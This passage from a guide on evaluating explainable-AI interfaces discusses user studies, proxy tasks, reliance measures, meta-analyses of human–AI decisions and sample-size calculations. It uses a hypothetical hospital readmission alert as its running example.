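Xuan and colleagues tested this online with 316 people, who saw either contributions or curves. One group got only the explanation and a short note on what it showed. A second could also use a chat that stated the explanation's limits, and a third used the full Navigator. People with a chat had to ask at least five questions about each of two practice applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chat. For six of the ten, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people recognised this.

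| Help during practice | Contributions | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Short note only | 29% | 16% |
| Chat that stated the limits | 50% | 34% |
| Full Navigator | 66% | 61% |

Stating the limits helped, but people with this version still got at least half of these questions wrong. Adding a suitable explanation helped significantly more. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the contrast between the two explanations makes the limits of the original clearer.

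The chats can't have helped only by teaching people to answer "cannot tell" more often, because people who saw contributions and used the Navigator also did better on the questions that had an answer, with 80% right compared with 68% for the note alone. However, the people with a chat spent about six minutes longer on the study, and no group got extra explanations without a statement of the limits. The experiment therefore shows that the combination works better than stating the limits alone, but not how much people would have learned from the extra explanations by themselves.

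During practice, 77.5% of the questions people asked the chats went beyond the explanation on the screen. People had to ask at least five questions, which probably raised that figure, but it still suggests that many readers will want more than a single explanation provides.

Stating an explanation's limits can also make it look worse. People who saw contributions rated them as less detailed when the chat only stated the limits than when they had just the short note. The ratings recovered with the full Navigator. A bank that adds a warning to Bob's chart should therefore put the missing answer beside it. Under the contributions, it could print "These bars do not show what would happen if a value changed", followed by the change that would have altered the decision. This would not require a chatbot, although Xuan and colleagues did not test a printed version.

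## Testing the interface with the right users, task and data

An explanation interface can suit its domain, users and data and still fail, because people may ignore the explanation, misread it or agree with it too easily. To find out whether this happens, designers have to test the interface with its intended users on the task it is meant to support, and score the results.

### Matching the test to the constraints

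The imagined hospital alert for patients with heart failure could have three versions. The first shows only the patient's risk of readmission within 30 days, the second adds a bar chart of each factor's contribution to that risk, and the third adds a sentence giving the main reason. The constraints that shaped the alert also determine most of the test's design.

The participants should be the clinicians who will receive the alert, including newly qualified ones. Their task should be to make the decision the alert supports, such as whether to arrange an early follow-up visit. They need the patient's record open beside the alert, about as much time as they would have on the ward, and the freedom to ignore the explanation.

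The cases should come from real past patients, with the usual missing values and odd entries, and the model has to be wrong about some of them. "Wrong" needs a careful definition for a risk score, because a model that gives five patients a 20% risk has made no mistake if one of them comes back. Errors are clearer when the record lists a drug the patient never took, or when the model has missed something obvious to anyone who reads the notes. A panel of senior clinicians can agree in advance on the right decision for each case.

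If the model errs on one case in twenty and each clinician judges twenty cases, she will meet only one error, which is too few to measure anything. The hospital can include more errors than usual, score the two kinds of case separately, and then weight the scores by how often the model is right in practice:

expected accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Here *p* is the share of cases the model gets right on the ward, *a* is the clinicians' accuracy on those cases and *b* is their accuracy on the cases it gets wrong. The correction isn't perfect, because people who see many errors may become more suspicious of the model than they would be at work.

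The hospital needs the version without an explanation to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the risk score, as in the experiment with neurosurgeons. The review *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025) reports that user studies often fail to evaluate the explanation separately from the rest of the system.

It also helps to know how much an explanation could improve people's accuracy if they used it as well as possible. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) compares this possible gain with the actual one. It reanalyzes two experiments and finds that effective use of the explanations could have raised accuracy over the AI's prediction alone by roughly 10% for spotting deceptive texts and roughly 15% for judging the sentiment of reviews. Designers should work on the presentation when the possible gain is large and the actual gain is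 small, but improving it won't help much if even the possible gain is small.

### Liking, understanding, reliance and decisions

A study needs a separate question or score for whether people like an explanation, understand it, reject the model's errors and find the right answer. Researchers often treat these four outcomes as interchangeable, but people can like an explanation they have misread, or understand it and still accept the model's errors. They can also distrust a wrong answer without finding the right one.

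| Outcome | Question or score for the hospital alert | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | "Which version would you rather have on the ward?" | Whether she reads it correctly |
| Understanding | Share of correct answers to questions such as "Which factor raised this patient's risk most?" | Whether she uses it when busy |
| Appropriate reliance | Share of right recommendations she accepts, minus the share of wrong ones she accepts | Whether she makes the right decision after rejecting a wrong one |
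| Better decisions | Share of follow-up decisions that match the panel's, compared with the version without an explanation | Whether the gain lasts for months |

The reliance score is zero both for someone who accepts all of the model's advice and for someone who accepts none. It measures agreement with the model, which is not quite the same as reliance, since a clinician might have made the same decision alone. Some researchers therefore record people's decisions before and after they see the advice. But asking for an initial decision makes people think harder, which changes what is being tested. Having a separate group decide the same cases without the AI avoids this problem but requires more participants.

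Tests with refused loan applicants need different measures because these applicants have no recommendation to accept or reject. A bank could test whether an applicant can find an error in her file or identify the change that would get her approved.

### An easier task with a different result

Many researchers ask participants to predict the model's output instead of making a decision themselves. This substitute, often called a proxy task, is cheap to run and easy to score, but it forces people to study the explanation, which busy users may not do. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether proxy tasks give the same results as real ones.

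Participants saw 24 photos of meals, with a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. It was wrong about six of them. For half of the photos, the explanation was four pictures of meals the AI classed as similar, and for the other half it was a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the other, people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them were given the AI's recommendations and explanations.

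| | Predicting the AI's decision | Judging the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation that most people trusted more | Similar meals (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Explanation that most people preferred | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Accuracy when the AI erred, similar meals / ingredients | 40% / 41% | 63% / 48% |

People's preferences reversed when the task changed, and on the real task they preferred the explanation with which they caught fewer errors. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, a mistake that is easy to see when four photos of fries appear beside the plate of churros.

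People doing the prediction task happened to prefer similar meals, the explanation that better helped people catch the AI's errors, but without any clear difference in their accuracy between the two explanations. Average accuracy on the real task would also have hidden the difference in catching errors. With an AI that was right 75% of the time, the weighted formula gives about 74% for similar meals and 73% for the ingredient list. The list would give higher average accuracy if the AI were right more than about 83% of the time, because people did slightly better with it when the AI was right (81% compared with 78%). That difference was not significant, so the 83% threshold is very uncertain.

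Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who saw explanations were more accurate (74%) than those who saw only the recommendation (68%). The evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.02 suggests, because only 19 people saw recommendations without explanations and the analysis seems to have treated each person's 24 answers as independent. Participants would have scored 75% by always agreeing with the AI.

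The task may not be the only cause of the reversal, because the two experiments also used different people, paid them differently ($2 and $5), and revealed the true fat content only in the prediction task. Repeating both experiments produced the same main results, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversal.

In a small follow-up study, eleven people, mostly graduate students, judged the meals while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar meals, as in the prediction task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking about the explanations made people pay more attention to them. The hospital can still use think-aloud sessions to learn how clinicians misread the alert, but it should measure their decisions in separate, silent sessions.

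Research on heatmaps also suggests that substitute tasks can make explanations look better than they are. In Müller's review, heatmaps helped less often when people had to classify the images themselves than when the task was about the AI.

### What researchers measure

Most papers on explainable AI do not involve users. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) describes a search of 18,254 papers, of which 128, or 0.7%, included a human evaluation. The researchers looked for terms such as "user experiments", so they may have missed papers that used other words, but probably too few to change this conclusion.

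Even in the user studies that Cappuccio and colleagues reviewed, researchers rarely scored decisions:

| What the study measured | Papers |
|---|---|
| Trust | 33 |
| Understandability | 30 |
| Usability | 24 |
| Satisfaction | 20 |
| Task performance | 14 |
| Transparency | 8 |

The counts are approximate, since another table in the review gives a different figure for trust, 28 papers. Cappuccio and colleagues call for more attention to transparency, but for interfaces that support decisions, the bigger gap is that few papers measure task performance. AI experts featured more in the studies of task performance, while domain experts were the main group who rated helpfulness. A hospital would want task performance tested with doctors, because it needs to know how well its own doctors decide with the interface.

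Zhang and colleagues found a similar reliance on opinions in their survey of 121 user studies. They sorted 126 measurements of explanations into six categories. Five categories, with 113 measurements, rely mainly on what participants report, such as whether an explanation was useful or satisfying. The other 13 measurements record behaviour, such as clicks on the explanation and time spent on it. Behaviour can be ambiguous too, because a long look can mean interest or confusion. The survey focused on measures of the explanation itself, so readers can't tell from it how many of the studies also scored decisions.

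Sample sizes ranged from 3 to 680, with a mean of about 95, and 81 of the 121 studies had fewer than 100 participants. Zhang and colleagues mention one field experiment among the 46 experiments that collected only quantitative data, and its participants used the system for four days. Little of this research can therefore show what happens once an explanation is no longer new.

Designers also can't easily compare their own results with published ones. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, a review of 73 papers, found that researchers had evaluated 30 qualities. Only 19 of the papers used an evaluation framework that another paper in the review also used. A trust rating of 4.1 out of 5 therefore means little by itself, and the hospital learns more by comparing its own versions of the interface under the same conditions.

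### Whether explanations improve joint decisions

The broadest evidence concerns people working with AI in general. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g* = −0.23). The combination brought gains when people were better than the AI and losses when the AI was better.

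*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update that covers only generative AI, found similar results. It used AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but again worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because few researchers had also tested the AI alone. The hospital should test the AI alone too, since otherwise it could see its clinicians' decisions improve without noticing that the AI would have done even better by itself.

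Vaccaro and colleagues compared different experiments and found that people gained more from AI in those where the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002). This does not show that the explanations caused the larger gain, because those experiments may also have had better models or more suitable tasks. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons.

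A better test compares people who had explanations with people who had the same AI without them. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled such comparisons from experiments in which people made decisions that were either right or wrong. Haag left out experiments where people predicted the model's output, which avoids the problem with substitute tasks.

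| Comparison | Pooled effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained AI and no AI (4,589 people) | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained AI and the same AI unexplained (7,706 people) | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

Most of the benefit therefore came with the AI's prediction. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.09 means that a randomly chosen person with an explanation would outscore a randomly chosen person without one about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

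Even that may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for instance from unclear randomisation or dropping participants afterwards. The effect was 0.28 in high-risk studies and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it was not significantly different from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07, with a confidence interval that just included zero.

These averages can hide larger gains and losses in particular settings, but there is less evidence about where they occur. The most consistent pattern, found by Vaccaro and colleagues, is that AI raised people's performance most when it was better than they were, which happened mainly in decision tasks. In creative tasks, people and AI alone were about equally good. Crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did. The gains also varied with the type of data, but studies of different data types differ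 in other ways too, so this variation isn't a good basis for choosing between an image and a table, for example. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples.

Reinhard, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 107 experiments without pooling their numbers. Few of the experiments measured task performance, and those that did had conflicting results. Some researchers reported that explanations improved understanding and made reliance more appropriate. Others found that explanations did not help or did harm, and attributed this to causes such as too much information or people looking for confirmation of their own views. The most studied user characteristic was domain expertise, which affects both how well explanations work and whether trust is appropriate. Reinhard and colleagues describe the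 task context as rather neglected. To control the errors, many experimenters used mock-ups instead of working AI systems.

There is still good reason to expect more from explanations in some expert work. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024), the source of the lung X-ray experiment, argues that experts can compare an explanation with their own knowledge and overrule the AI when the two conflict. Practice may also matter. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) calls for experiments that test how people learn to work with an AI. The hospital could do this by telling clinicians the right answers to some practice cases, then testing them again a few weeks later.

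### How many participants a comparison needs

Suppose the hospital wants to compare its three versions in pairs, with a different group of clinicians using each version, and to detect a medium effect of *d* = 0.5, or half a standard deviation. If the standard deviation of clinicians' accuracy is 10 percentage points, this is a difference of 5 points, or one case in twenty.

Three comparisons give chance three opportunities to produce a significant result. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by three, which gives 0.0167. The hospital also wants 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. The number of people in each group is then approximately

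n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² / d² = 2 × (2.39 + 1.28)² / 0.5² ≈ 108

where z₁ = 2.39 comes from the corrected threshold and z₂ = 1.28 from the power. Allowing for the fact that the test must estimate the standard deviation from the sample raises this to about 110 per group, or 330 people in all.

Collaris and colleagues calculated that they needed 288 people to compare their three SHAP charts. Each person used two of the charts, so they would have provided 192 sets of answers per chart. The 288 therefore isn't directly comparable with 330, but both calculations give a sample size of around 300.

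If every clinician used all three versions, the hospital would need only about 57 clinicians, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between a clinician's scores on any two versions. It would have to vary the order of the versions and use different patients for each. Clinicians might still learn something from the bar chart that helps them when they see the risk score alone, which would make the versions look more alike than they are.

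Both calculations assume a medium effect. Detecting the average effect of 0.09 that Haag found would take about 2,600 people per group at a significance threshold of 0.05, even with just two versions to compare. If the hospital finds no significant difference with 110 people per group, it can't conclude that the explanation makes no difference. It should report the confidence interval, which shows how large a benefit or harm would be consistent with the data.

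### When only a dozen specialists are available

Most hospitals can't recruit 57 heart failure specialists, let alone 330. If twelve specialists each use both versions of the interface, the study has 90% power only for effects of at least about one standard deviation of the differences between their paired scores. If they are split into two groups of six, the effect must be about two standard deviations of the scores themselves, which is far larger than the effect an explanation is likely to have. Adding cases makes each specialist's score more precise, but twelve people are still too few to show how much specialists differ from one another.

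Small groups are much better at finding problems, as the clinical comparison with five participants showed. If one in five specialists would misread a chart in a particular way, the chance that at least one in a group of twelve does so is 1 − 0.8¹² = 93%. For a mistake that one in ten would make, the chance is 72%. But if none of the twelve makes a particular mistake, up to about 22% of all specialists might still make it, at 95% confidence.

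The hospital could therefore save its specialists' time for questions that only they can help answer, such as whether they notice an implausible reason or act differently because of it. A larger group of other staff can test whether the labels are clear and whether people read the bars correctly. The hospital should also narrow the versions to two before the specialists see them.

After that, it could introduce the alert on one ward and record which recommendations clinicians accept or overrule and what happens to the patients. This is slower than an experiment, and other changes on the ward can affect the results, but it tests the alert with the real users, task and data.

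### Signs of a failed test

- Crowd workers stand in for doctors. They can show that a label is confusing, but not whether a cardiologist would notice a bad reason.
- Participants predict the model's output, and the researchers present the result as evidence of better decisions.
- The model is right about every case, so agreeing with it always looks like good judgement.
- No group uses the AI without explanations, or everyone sees the explained version last, after practising on the others.
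- Accuracy appears only as an average, with no separate figures for the cases where the model is right and where it is wrong.
- The cases are tidier than the real data. Examples are records with no missing values, or speech that actors recorded in a studio for a system meant for call centres.
- Participants have as long as they like to study an explanation that users will see for a few seconds.
- The researchers exclude many participants after seeing the results, under rules they did not set beforehand.
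- Twenty people show no significant difference between two designs, and the team concludes that the designs are equally good.
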